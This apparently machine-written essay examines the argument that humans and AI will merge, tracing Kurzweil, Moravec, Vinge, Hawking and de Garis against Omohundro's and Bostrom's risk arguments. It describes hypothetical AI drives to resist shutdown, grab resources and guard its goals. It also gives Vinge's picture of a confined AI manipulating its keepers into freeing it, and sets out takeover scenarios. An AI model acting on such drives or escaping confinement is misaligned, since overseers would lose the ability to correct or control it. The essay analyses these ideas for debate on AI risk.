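# The human–machine merger objection: will AI be a separate agent, or part of us?

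## What the merger objection claims and what it opposes

The merger objection holds that people and AI will become one system, so it is a mistake to picture AI as a separate agent with alien goals. Its best-known advocate, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, was still making the argument in November 2026, when he said of AI in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026): "It did not come from Mars. We created that." Many other transhumanists, people who want to use technology to take humans past their biological limits, hold some version of this view. They oppose the argument, which philosophers and computer scientists have developed since about 2008, that a capable enough machine could be dangerous to people without wishing them harm.

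### The agent with goals of its own

That line of argument starts from a minimal definition of an agent. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave one in a March 2008 talk, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He said an intelligent system is one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition does not require feelings or consciousness, and he applied it whatever the goal was and whether the system ran on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

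In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which serves one purpose as well as another. One of his examples is an AI whose only basic aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such an AI could be a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Bostrom allows a few weak limits. For instance, a very stupid system might not have room for very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

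Bostrom also wrote that an AI can be "far less human-like in its motivations than a space alien". An alien would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its young, whereas a machine need not. This doesn't contradict Kurzweil's line about Mars, because Kurzweil was talking about where AI comes from and Bostrom about what it might want.

Instrumental convergence is the reason to doubt that a machine that counts sand would be harmless. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Omohundro set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, and Bostrom gave it its present name and a more general form in 2012. Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so its goal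 gives it a reason to prevent that. Extra hardware and energy would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them, and no reason to care whom it hurts in doing so. It also has a reason to guard its goal against tampering, because a future version with a different goal would stop playing.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a careful designer might be able to prevent them. Bostrom disliked the word. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet most people have good reason to do it, and he thought a machine would likewise seek resources because it had reason to, without having a drive to. A modest goal also doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count.

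*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, surveys the resulting worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. It says that mere indifference to human values could be enough for such a system to threaten human survival, and it describes two ways this could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer easily replace those systems, or the systems might rapidly become far more numerous or intelligent, for example by improving their own software. The passage from human-level AI to superintelligence is called the "takeoff". A soft takeoff lasts years or decades, and a hard one lasts days to months. At either speed, the danger depends on machines and people being separate, each with their own goals, and the merger objection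 denies that they will be separate.

### Ways of merging

"Merging" covers procedures ranging from fairly ordinary to far beyond present technology. The philosopher David Chalmers sorted through most of them in *The Singularity* (2010).

The mildest form of merger is augmentation, which means raising a living person's mental abilities with drugs, genes, implants or external devices. Chalmers adds surgery and even education to the list. He also includes the "extended mind", the idea he and Andy Clark put forward in 1998 that a brain embedded in a sophisticated enough environment forms a larger thinking system with it. A more intimate kind of augmentation uses a brain–computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. If enough of a person's thinking comes to run in the device, the result is a hybrid, a single thinking system with a biological part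 and a machine part. Chalmers stipulates that hybrids count as artificial, so in his usage a sufficiently clever person with an implant is an AI of greater than human level. Other writers use "AI" only for the machine, and some disagreements about merger are about which definition to use.

Gradual replacement goes further. In the most discussed version, a microscopic device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and moves on to the next, until no biological neurons remain. Whole brain emulation aims at the same result by copying a particular brain into a computer model detailed enough to behave as that brain would. One proposed method is to freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the record into a simulation, which destroys the original. A person's mind running on a computer in this way is called an upload. A scanner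 that could capture the same detail from outside the skull would spare the original brain, but Chalmers conceded in 2010 that no such technology was on the horizon.

De novo AI is AI that people design or train without starting from a particular brain. Chalmers mentions direct programming, artificial evolution and machine learning as ways to build it, and machine learning later produced the language models of the 2020s. De novo AI differs from an upload in its origin, since both could run on the same chips. Chalmers makes nearly the same distinction between "human-based" and "non-human-based" AI.

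He also asks where people would fit in a world with minds much greater than theirs, and finds four possibilities: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. This could happen in two ways. Enhanced people might be the first greater-than-human intelligence, or that intelligence might first appear by another route and people might join it later, perhaps because its designers had made it value human enhancement. Both count as merger, but in the second case a powerful, separate AI exists for a while, and the outcome depends on its goals.

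### Three claims that travel together

The merger objection can include a forecast, a claim about values and a claim about framing. Advocates often assert several of these at once, and critics often answer only one.

The forecast is that there will be no powerful AI apart from us. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that computers would stop being "discrete objects" and become a web running through the environment, our bodies and our brains. He calls the culmination of this process the Singularity and dates it to about 2045. After that, according to the book's opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, there will be "no distinction" between human and machine. Other writers use the same word for a runaway growth of machine intelligence, whether or not people are part of it. So someone who expects "the Singularity" may be expecting either the merger or the separate AI that the merger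 is supposed to rule out.

For the forecast to be true, at least one of the routes would have to give people mental powers comparable to those of the best de novo AI. It would also have to do so in time, which is easier if the takeoff is soft. The forecast covers every powerful system, so it would be false if a billion people had excellent implants but one laboratory ran a separate superintelligence. A weaker version allows separate AIs to exist, but it requires merged humans to keep pace with them indefinitely, even with whatever biology they still have.

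Forecasting a merger is also different from recommending one. Sotala and Yampolskiy list merging with machines among the most promising medium-term responses to the danger, along with regulation and confinement. That is advice for people who think the danger is real. Someone who accepts the forecast expects the merger to happen anyway and does not expect AI to become a separate agent.

The value claim is that a merged system keeps human values. Chalmers finds this likely for basic values, since each human-based system is either an extended human or a copy of one, but he expects less basic values to drift somewhat. Emulations that value self-preservation, as people do, might therefore value emulations more than other people would. Bostrom also thinks an emulation might inherit the motives of its human template and keep some of them after enhancement to superintelligence, but he warns that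 its goals could easily become corrupted during or after uploading.

The value claim holds only if copying or extending a brain preserves whatever makes a person care about things, and if every later upgrade preserves it too. A hybrid's machine part may itself be de novo AI, in which case the human part must also keep setting the aims. The claim also doesn't specify whose values must survive. An upload inherits the values of the person copied, so even a dictator's upload would satisfy the claim.

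Whether the person survives is a separate question. The philosopher Susan Schneider warned in Fortune that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". She may well be right, but the value claim could still hold, because a successor who was not you might want the same things you did.

The framing claim is that "humans against AI" misdescribes what is happening. Kurzweil has given at least two grounds for it. In remarks in TechSpot's *Transhumanist author predicts artificial super intelligence, immortality, singularity*, he rejected the picture of "us versus AI" because "AI is going inside ourselves". This ground restates the forecast, so it holds only if the forecast is right. The line about Mars rests instead on the fact that people made AI, which is already true of a program in a data centre with no connection to anyone's brain.

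The framing claim therefore needs a criterion for being "part of us". Candidates include human origin, physical connection, human control and shared purposes, and the same machine can meet some and not others. By origin alone, Omohundro's chess robot is as much a part of us as a cochlear implant. For the claim to count against the warnings, meeting the criterion must also make some difference to how the system will behave. Kurzweil does not always use the claim against the warnings. In a conversation reported in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he called the threats of AI "real and serious" while denying that they amounted to an alien invasion.

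Either claim could in practice be true without the other. If only the forecast is true, no AI stands apart from humanity, but the hybrids that run the world may want things no human ever wanted. If only the value claim is true, uploads have good human values but share the planet with a separate AI such as the sand-counter. Anyone who wants to dismiss the warnings altogether because of merger needs both claims to be true.

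### Possible minds and actual ones

A merger advocate can accept the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible in principle, and he says in a footnote that it does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, which defends a narrower version of the thesis, likewise argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals *can* exist in our universe. The merger advocate can reply that such agents will not exist, because the powerful minds of the future will grow out of human ones. Similarly, a six-legged mammal is physically possible, but nobody expects to find one, because mammals descend from ancestors with four limbs.

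Bostrom's paper lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want: from the competence and intentions of its designers, from the human template if it has one, and from the means that almost any agent would find useful. Advocates of merger are in effect betting that the second will apply. They can still accept instrumental convergence. An enhanced person would have much the same reasons as the chess robot to stay alive and gather resources, but they argue that the resources would then serve a human being's ends.

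This makes the merger objection different from another reply to the same warnings, one that is easily confused with it and that attacks orthogonality itself. Chalmers contrasts David Hume, who thought that a being could have any values at all, however rational it was, with Immanuel Kant, who thought that some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, a sufficiently intelligent sand-counter might see that its goal was pointless and give it up. A believer in merger can agree with Hume, as Chalmers is inclined to do, and suppose that the sand-counter would count for ever if anyone built it.

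Bostrom goes beyond arguing about what is possible in one claim, that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Advocates of merger do have to answer this claim, because it bears on which minds we are likely to get. They can reply that human values are hard to put into a machine that starts without them, whereas a copied or extended brain already has them, so nobody needs to write them down. This reply covers only minds that start from a brain, so it is only as strong as the forecast that powerful minds will start that way.

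## 1988–2005: Kurzweil's case that humans and machines will become one

Others proposed that people merge with machines before Kurzweil did. By 1993, a roboticist and a science-fiction writer had each worked out a version of the idea, and neither thought it made separate machines unlikely or harmless. Kurzweil came much closer to that conclusion in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), although several of his admissions in the book weaken it.

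### Moravec's brain surgeon

The roboticist was Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, whose book *Mind Children* appeared in October 1988. In *After Life* (1989), an essay adapted from the book, he wrote that he expected computers to match the brain's raw power within a few decades. He based his estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than any other major part of the nervous system. About a million fibres connect it to the brain, and each carries roughly ten results a second, such as whether something is moving in one patch of the image. A computer vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina's work was equivalent to about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec compromised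 by multiplying the retina's figure by 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that level by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030.

He thought intelligent machines would come out of the robot industry. Companies would sell general-purpose robots to factories and then to households. Each generation would gain abilities in roughly the order in which animals had evolved them, starting with simple learning and going on to an inner simulation of the world. By about 2030 the makers could add reasoning from conventional AI research. No stage involves copying anyone's brain, so the result would be de novo AI.

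He worried that people would miss out. He did not want to spend a long life "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while they described their discoveries in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering would not help much, because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, while computer components already switched billions of times. An engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". Transplanting a brain into a robot body would solve most physical problems but leave the brain as limited as before.

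His solution was to move the mind out of the brain one layer at a time. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres and pick up the signals passing between neurons. The surgeon uses this data to write a program that models the layer. The program runs on a nearby computer and receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs almost perfectly match the tissue's. The patient then presses a button that makes electrodes override the real layer with the simulated one. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the cells and moves down to the next layer. At the end, the skull is empty and the mind is running on the computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body.

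Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* offered gentler routes for anyone too squeamish for this. A surgeon could cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and wire both cut ends to a computer. At first the computer would only pass messages between the halves and learn from them. Later it would insert messages of its own, and as the brain deteriorated with age, the computer would take over the lost functions. Another route came from Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, in which an old woman who is growing senile writes computer routines to replace each ability as she loses it. In both cases the machine part grows while the biological part declines, and Kurzweil later built his forecast around the same process.

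Moravec called mind transfer a solution to "the annoying certainty" that machines would overtake us in every area. In his account, the surgeon is a robot that works from a comprehensive understanding of the human brain, so very capable machines already exist before the first person merges with one. People would have to live through the arrival of those machines before anyone could join them. This is the later of the two ways Chalmers thought integration could happen, and it gives no reason to ignore warnings about separate AI.

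Moravec also expected the transferred mind to change a great deal. Someone who thought a thousand times faster might find ordinary life unbearably dull, so one of the first edits would be to delay boredom. Memory would also have to grow, and people would then take in skills and memories from others, until most of what they remembered had happened to somebody else. He presented this as an exciting prospect, but it is hard to tell which human values would survive.

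### Vinge's second road

In March 1993, Vinge, a fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could come about: computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks might "wake up" together with their users; the link between computers and people might become so close that the users counted as superhumanly intelligent; or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

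Most people discussing superhuman intelligence had only the first of these in mind. Vinge wanted them to take networks and human–computer interfaces just as seriously, an approach he called "intelligence amplification". It covers much of what is now called augmentation. He thought it was probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Someone amplifying a person starts with a working mind and doesn't have to find out what a mind is and then build one.

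He also thought that amplification was already happening, mostly without its developers recognising it. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, and that every improvement in finding and sharing information amplified human intelligence a little more. Most of the projects he recommended were modest, such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, better software for group work, and ways to use a computer without sitting in front of it. He expected the use of the internet as a combined human and machine tool to advance faster than anything else on his list, and he thought it might bring on the Singularity first.

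Vinge was less hopeful about wiring computers directly into brains. He thought a link that carried even 100 bits a second would help stroke victims, and one into the optic nerve might carry a million. But he thought adding a high-bandwidth connection to the brain's existing pathways, which Kurzweil's forecast requires, would be "vastly more intractable". Putting a grid of receivers into a fully formed brain would certainly not be enough. The grid might have to be there while the brain was forming, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos.

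Vinge had hoped to show that amplification was clearly safer than AI, since people would take part in it. After reviewing his own proposals, he could say only that they might give us more options. One of his reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He added that humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them compete in deadly earnest, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than "one with a kernel based on fang and talon". Vinge still found merger attractive and thought the best we could ask for was that humans become their own successors. But he had found a serious problem for the claim that a merged system would be safe because it kept human values, since the human part might be the dangerous one.

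### From faster computers to merged minds

Kurzweil came to the idea of merger gradually. He ended his first book, written in the mid-to-late 1980s, with the prospect of machine intelligence indistinguishable from that of its human makers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described an increasingly intimate connection between humans and machines. *The Singularity Is Near* turned this into an argument with numbers and dates.

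Kurzweil's case begins with what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to create the next, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. People also put more money into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. He estimated that the rate of fundamental technical innovation was doubling every decade, and the power of information technology about every year. He therefore expected about 20,000 years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the pace of the early 2000s.

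To support the law, Kurzweil plots turning points from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with time before the present on one axis and time until the next event on the other. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line. He anticipates the complaint that he picked events to suit himself by adding fifteen lists from other sources, which show the same trend. The lists answer that complaint, but they do less to rule out the possibility that everyone who compiles such a list knows recent history in more detail than ancient history, which would produce much the same line. The later steps of his argument depend mostly on his figures for the price of computing, which are easier to check.

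In chapter 3 Kurzweil estimates how much computing a brain does. He uses a later version of Moravec's retina calculation, which scales up by weight. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the neurons in the relevant part of the retina, which gives about 10¹⁴ instructions a second, ten times Moravec's 1989 figure. A model of part of the auditory system gives a similar answer. Locating sounds as well as a person does takes about 10¹¹ calculations a second, and the regions responsible hold at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons. Simulating 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum took about 10⁸ calculations a second, which scales up to 10¹⁵ for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons. Kurzweil rounds up to 10¹⁶ to be safe.

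These figures are for reproducing what each region of the brain does. An upload has to reproduce a particular person, and Kurzweil thinks this may require simulating individual connections, which would take more computation. If each of the 10¹¹ neurons has about 1,000 connections, and each connection can reset in five milliseconds, the brain performs roughly 10¹⁶ transactions a second. Modelling one transaction takes about 1,000 calculations, so the total is about 10¹⁹ calculations a second.

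| Goal | Calculations per second | Memory in bits | When $1,000 would buy the computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the abilities of a human brain | 10¹⁶ | 10¹³ | About 2020 |
| Upload a particular person | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁸ | Early 2030s |

Even large errors in these estimates would have a limited effect on Kurzweil's forecast, because he assumes that computing power will keep growing exponentially. If the brain needed a thousand times more computation than he thought, the Singularity would come about eight years later. If it needed a billion times more, the delay would be about twenty-one years. This argument covers only errors about the amount of computation, since extra hardware doesn't help someone who doesn't know what program to run on it.

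Kurzweil expected the program to come from reverse-engineering the brain, or working out how it operates from scans and models. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He predicted that in the 2020s nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the capillaries, would scan a living brain from the inside. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and, by 2029, a computer that would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

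The machine of 2029 would be de novo AI. Its designers would combine principles from the human brain with methods from other AI research, without copying or extending any particular person. Kurzweil's forecast therefore includes a separate machine of human-level intelligence. The merger could absorb it only if people were gaining machine intelligence of their own at about the same time.

Nanobots are supposed to make this possible too. Besides scanning the brain, they would exchange signals with its neurons to create virtual reality from within the nervous system and to extend a person's intelligence. In chapter 4, Kurzweil predicts this will start in the 2020s. Nanobots would help first with routine functions such as sensory processing and memory, and later with skills, pattern recognition and logical analysis.

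Biological intelligence has an essentially fixed capacity, but Kurzweil expected the machine intelligence in our brains to at least double in power every year. If someone's implants began with a hundredth of the brain's capacity, they would have 1.28 times its capacity after seven doublings and about 10,000 times after twenty. He expected the nonbiological portion of our intelligence to predominate by the 2030s and to be billions of times more capable by the 2040s, when the biological portion would be "of increasingly little consequence". By then, people would have uploaded themselves gradually, without quite noticing. He also expected sudden scan-and-copy uploading by the end of the 2030s, but thought the gradual kind would do more to change civilization.

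This arithmetic works only if the two parts think as one mind. Someone whose phone doubles in power every year does not become twice as clever each time, because only so much can pass between the phone and its owner. A network of nanobots would have the same problem if either the connection or the slow biological part limited its speed, so Vinge's doubts about high-bandwidth links matter here. If that limit were removed and the machine part could do nearly all the thinking with little help from the brain, someone would have to explain why it is still that person's intelligence and not a separate AI inside their head.

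Kurzweil bases his date for the Singularity, 2045, on a different calculation. He estimates that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new machines will then supply at least 10²⁶ calculations a second, which equals his estimate for all human brains combined (10¹⁰ people at 10¹⁶ each). He does not call this the Singularity because it will not yet profoundly expand our intelligence. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, giving a single year's new machines a billion times the capacity of all human brains today.

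Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a merger of humans and machines, but he dates it to 2045 by estimating when the world will have a certain amount of computer hardware, and he treats all of that hardware as ours. The date would be the same if every computer were in a data centre and nobody had a nanobot in their head.

Kurzweil's forecast also leaves little room for the nanobots to arrive later than the machines. He expects machines to gain access to their own designs and improve them in a cycle that "unaided human intelligence will not be able to follow". Vinge described a similar runaway, but Kurzweil thinks people will have help from the nanobots by then. If the machines came on time and the nanobots came twenty years late, there would be a long period in which self-improving AI was separate from ordinary people.

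### The exchange with Bill Joy

Kurzweil's fullest discussion of the danger grew out of a public argument. In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an article in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, called the article a controversial challenge to technologists to consider the moral issues of their work. Joy wanted researchers to give up, or "relinquish", some broad fields.

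Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise + Peril* that October, and reused much of the reply in chapter 8 of his book. He agreed with more of the warning than his reputation as an optimist would suggest. He wrote that he had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention, and that in debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible. The two men disagreed about the remedy. Kurzweil argued that if governments banned a whole field, the work would continue underground and the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. Nanotechnology in any case had no central programme to stop, because it came from many projects that made things smaller for different reasons. Vinge had similarly argued in 1993 that a law against superhuman AI would merely ensure that someone else got it first.

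Kurzweil was willing to accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as an agreement among nanotechnologists not to build devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also liked a design called the broadcast architecture, in which a self-copying device must fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so its owners can stop the copying by withholding them. As evidence that society could manage such dangers, he pointed to computer viruses. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences had developed in response. He estimated the damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit from the computers and communication links they infected.

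Viruses and nanobots are not intelligent, however. In 2000 Kurzweil asked whether we could count on superintelligent robots to remain "reliably friendly to mere humans", but he gave no answer. When he reused the sentence in chapter 8, he changed the ending to "mere biological humans". The added word allows for nonbiological humans, and his 2005 answer depends on them.

### Markets in place of safeguards

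By 2005 Kurzweil saw each new technology as the defence against the one before. Nanotechnology would protect people from engineered diseases, and strong AI (AI of at least human level) would help protect them from rogue nanotechnology, but no later technology would protect them from strong AI.

Kurzweil concedes in chapter 8 that the safeguards he recommends for nanotechnology will not work for AI. The broadcast architecture relies on devices that are too stupid to get round it. But intelligence, he says, is "inherently impossible to control", because a greater intelligence will always find a way past measures devised by a lesser one. Vinge had reached a similar conclusion about confining an AI. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Within a few years of the readers' own time, he argued, they could surely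 give their masters "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

Kurzweil then discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who used the term "friendly AI" for a machine that could rewrite itself yet stay friendly to people and keep supporting their values, and who was trying to work out how this might be done. Yudkowsky argued that because a self-improving AI could not be recalled, its designers would have to "get it right the first time" and avoid any error they could not recover from. Kurzweil says that such proposals are useful for discussion, but that nobody can yet devise a strategy that will "absolutely ensure" that a future AI has human ethics and values.

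Kurzweil conflates two objections. The first, that intelligence is impossible to control, counts against plans to confine an AI, but friendly AI is a plan to give the machine good goals so that it won't try to escape. The second, that there is no absolute guarantee, does count against Yudkowsky, but it counts just as much against Kurzweil, who says there will be no absolute protection against strong AI.

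His alternative is an open market in which technology advances in small steps, each "subject to market acceptance". He calls the argument subtle and gives it only a few sentences, but the rest of the chapter suggests how it is meant to work. Strong AI will emerge from many separate efforts, and people will gradually take it into their infrastructure and then into their bodies and brains. At each step they can refuse a product that serves them badly, and its makers can fix it before the next version. Defences against computer viruses improved in roughly this way, in an industry with almost no regulation. The products that last should therefore suit the values of a great many people. Secret government programmes would escape this test, and Kurzweil thought that they, and the underground work that would inevitably accompany them, would make dangerous uses more likely to dominate.

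Kurzweil's disagreement with Yudkowsky is largely about whether people will be able to undo their mistakes. Trial and error works well when people can recover from a bad step. If one bad step can produce an AI that nobody can switch off, the market will react too late. Kurzweil's own forecast makes this hard to rule out, since he expects machines to redesign themselves faster than unaided people can follow, and buyers cannot sensibly judge a step they do not understand. He could reply that the buyers will have machine intelligence of their own, but then the market would be a safeguard only if the merger were already well under way. Markets also respond to what buyers want, so a product could sell extremely well while harming people who never bought it.

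Kurzweil acknowledged that merging would bring dangers of its own. Software viruses were mostly a nuisance in 2005, but he expected the stakes to be "immeasurably greater" once software ran in our brains and bodies. He also thought governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor that software, and he called the potential for abuse obvious.

### "Because it will be us"

Soon after recommending the market, Kurzweil states the merger objection. He predicts that AI will be intimately embedded in our bodies and brains, and writes, "As such, it will reflect our values because it will be us." The claim that AI will be embedded in us is a forecast, and calling the result "us" is a definition. Neither is enough to show that AI will reflect our values.

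Kurzweil predicts that AI will be inside us. This could turn out to be true or false, like his predictions about computing power, brain models, nanobots and the machine of 2029. He had more evidence for some of these predictions than for others. He had a century of data on the price of computing, but for nanobots that could exchange signals with billions of neurons, he had only early neural implants and an argument that miniaturisation would continue.

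Kurzweil defines AI as human. In chapter 8 he counts nonbiological intelligence "derived from our human civilization as still human", and in the opening chapter he says that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". No discovery could refute this, because it is a decision about how to use a word. By that usage, even Bostrom's sand-counting AI is human. Moravec had taken a similar view of robots that nobody merges with. Kurzweil quotes him calling the robots of the 2040s our "evolutionary heirs", which would grow from us and share our goals and values.

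The word "us" therefore has two meanings in Kurzweil's sentence. If it means human civilization and everything that comes from it, AI will certainly be us, which is why the sentence sounds certain. But as with his later line about Mars, AI's origin does not settle what it will value. The sentence is relevant to the danger only if "us" means the minds of living people and their extensions, because AI that is us in this sense might well share our values. That will happen only if the nanobots work, arrive in time and connect every powerful system to somebody.

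The book has a better argument that falls between the two. Kurzweil says that even nonbiological forms of intelligence will derive from biological design, and a machine modelled on the human brain might be more like us than one that wasn't. But he expects some of its emotional responses to differ from ours, because they will suit far more capable bodies. People also vary a good deal in what they value. In an imaginary conversation in chapter 4, Sigmund Freud asks whose brain the engineers will copy, and mentions a genius, a gifted artist and a serial murderer among the candidates. Kurzweil replies that it will ultimately be all of them, since the same basic principles underlie every brain. If so, knowing those principles does not tell us whether the machine will be kind. Kurzweil accepts elsewhere that the Singularity will amplify our ability to act on our destructive inclinations, which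 is much the same worry as Vinge's about fang and talon.

Even a successful merger would leave out anyone who declined it. Kurzweil admits that the chance to enhance ourselves does not necessarily reassure people who want to stay as they are and still be the most intelligent beings around. He predicts that superhuman intelligences will appear to these people as "devoted servants", and that satisfying their wishes will take only a trivial portion of the new intellectual power. But for them AI would still be a separate agent, and they would depend on its goodwill. Kurzweil expects AI to have great respect for its biological heritage, but the merger was supposed to make such hopes about AI's motives unnecessary.

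He is open about such hopes when he lists his recommendations at the end of chapter 8. He wants antiviral drugs, faster approval of treatments and random blood monitoring for new pathogens to defend against engineered diseases, and he had asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year. He proposes that we guard against dangerous AI by fostering liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity in society now, so that future machines will reflect them. "If this sounds vague, it is," he adds. He calls the strategy "certainly not foolproof" but considers it our primary means of influencing strong AI.

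Kurzweil also expects the merger to be a phase. During what he calls the transbiological era, machine intelligence will be deeply integrated with biological intelligence, and its creators' values will govern how they apply their new powers. A postbiological era will eventually follow, for which he writes only that "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential". Since he expects the biological portion of our intelligence to matter little by the 2040s, the period in which he says human values will govern might last only a decade or two.

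## 2001–2008: The reply that AI built from scratch would outpace enhanced humans

In September 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking called for direct connections between brains and computers. The German magazine *Focus* had asked him whether robots with superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered human "super race" was more likely to succeed mankind. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) reproduces his original English answer, which he gave to Kurzweil's website. He thought genetic engineering would improve people slowly, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change to the genetic code. Computers were doubling their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate they would double twelve times, a roughly 4,000-fold improvement, before the first engineered children grew up. Hawking saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence,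 and take over", and he wanted the connections urgently so that computers would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it.

Hawking was recommending a merger, whereas Kurzweil forecast one.

Hawking's advice reached most English readers garbled, because journalists translated the interview back from German. *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001), a news report from Berlin, opened by claiming that people would have to improve themselves through genetic engineering to compete. Kurzweil answered this version on 5 September, nine days before his website published Hawking's own wording.

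Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, agreed with Hawking about how fast machine intelligence was growing, but rejected genetic engineering as a way to keep up. He called waiting for an engineered generation to grow up "absurdly slow". Gene therapy for adults, which nobody had mastered, would still leave people with brains built to DNA's specifications. Electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the connections between neurons, and machines could share knowledge instantly. Kurzweil expected engineers to finish reverse-engineering the brain within thirty years, which would give machines human pattern recognition as well.

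He welcomed the direct connection, which he had been recommending for years. He wanted to make it with nanobots in wireless contact with neurons all over the brain, which would add many trillions of connections to the brain's existing hundred trillion. But he thought even nanobot links would keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until about the middle of the century. He credited Moravec with observing that a hybrid brain will ultimately be "99.999…% nonbiological", which makes the biological portion "pretty trivial".

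Sotala and Yampolskiy cite this reply in their survey and report the time limit correctly. They also write that Kurzweil was making the same argument as the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, which is only half right. Both men thought the human part of a hybrid would shrink to almost nothing. De Garis concluded that an advanced hybrid would hardly differ from a machine, but Kurzweil was untroubled, because all this intelligence would still be "derivative of biological human intelligence". He used this argument from AI's origin again in 2005, when he wrote that AI would reflect our values "because it will be us".

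Kurzweil did not spell out what would happen to hybrids after mid-century. They might fall behind AI that isn't slowed by brain tissue, or they might keep growing as fast as any AI because they had effectively become AI. The second reading fits better with his remark about 99.999 per cent and his prediction in *We Are Becoming Cyborgs* (2002) that people will ultimately be more nonbiological than biological. Both readings pose some difficulty for the merger objection. If hybrids fall behind, separate AIs overtake merged people at about the date Kurzweil later chose for the Singularity. If hybrids keep up by becoming almost entirely machine, the warnings about machine goals apply to them too.

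### De Garis and the shrinking human part

De Garis ran a group at Utah State University that was trying to build artificial brains, and he feared what would follow if such work succeeded. In *The Artilect War* (2001), a draft of a book he published in 2005, he expected machines trillions of trillions of times as intelligent as people to become possible in the twenty-first century. He called them "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". He thought the people who wanted to build them would end up at war with the people who didn't, and that billions would die.

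Some of his readers came very close to the merger objection when they suggested that people could avoid the war by turning themselves into artilects, one component at a time. One of them, who had heard him lecture in Melbourne, thought that people and artilects might gradually become each other.

In reply, De Garis calculated that a grain of sugar has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a brain. He expected engineers to be able to store a bit on a single atom by about 2020. If a mother added a grain with that capacity to her baby's brain, the child would use about a trillionth of its mental capacity for human thoughts. De Garis called the result an "artilect in human disguise" and said that the mother would in effect have killed her baby. An artilect the size of an asteroid would have about 10⁴⁰ components, compared with his figure of 10¹⁰ neurons for a person, so he argued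 that a person who added that many components would be "negligibly different" from an artilect built from scratch.

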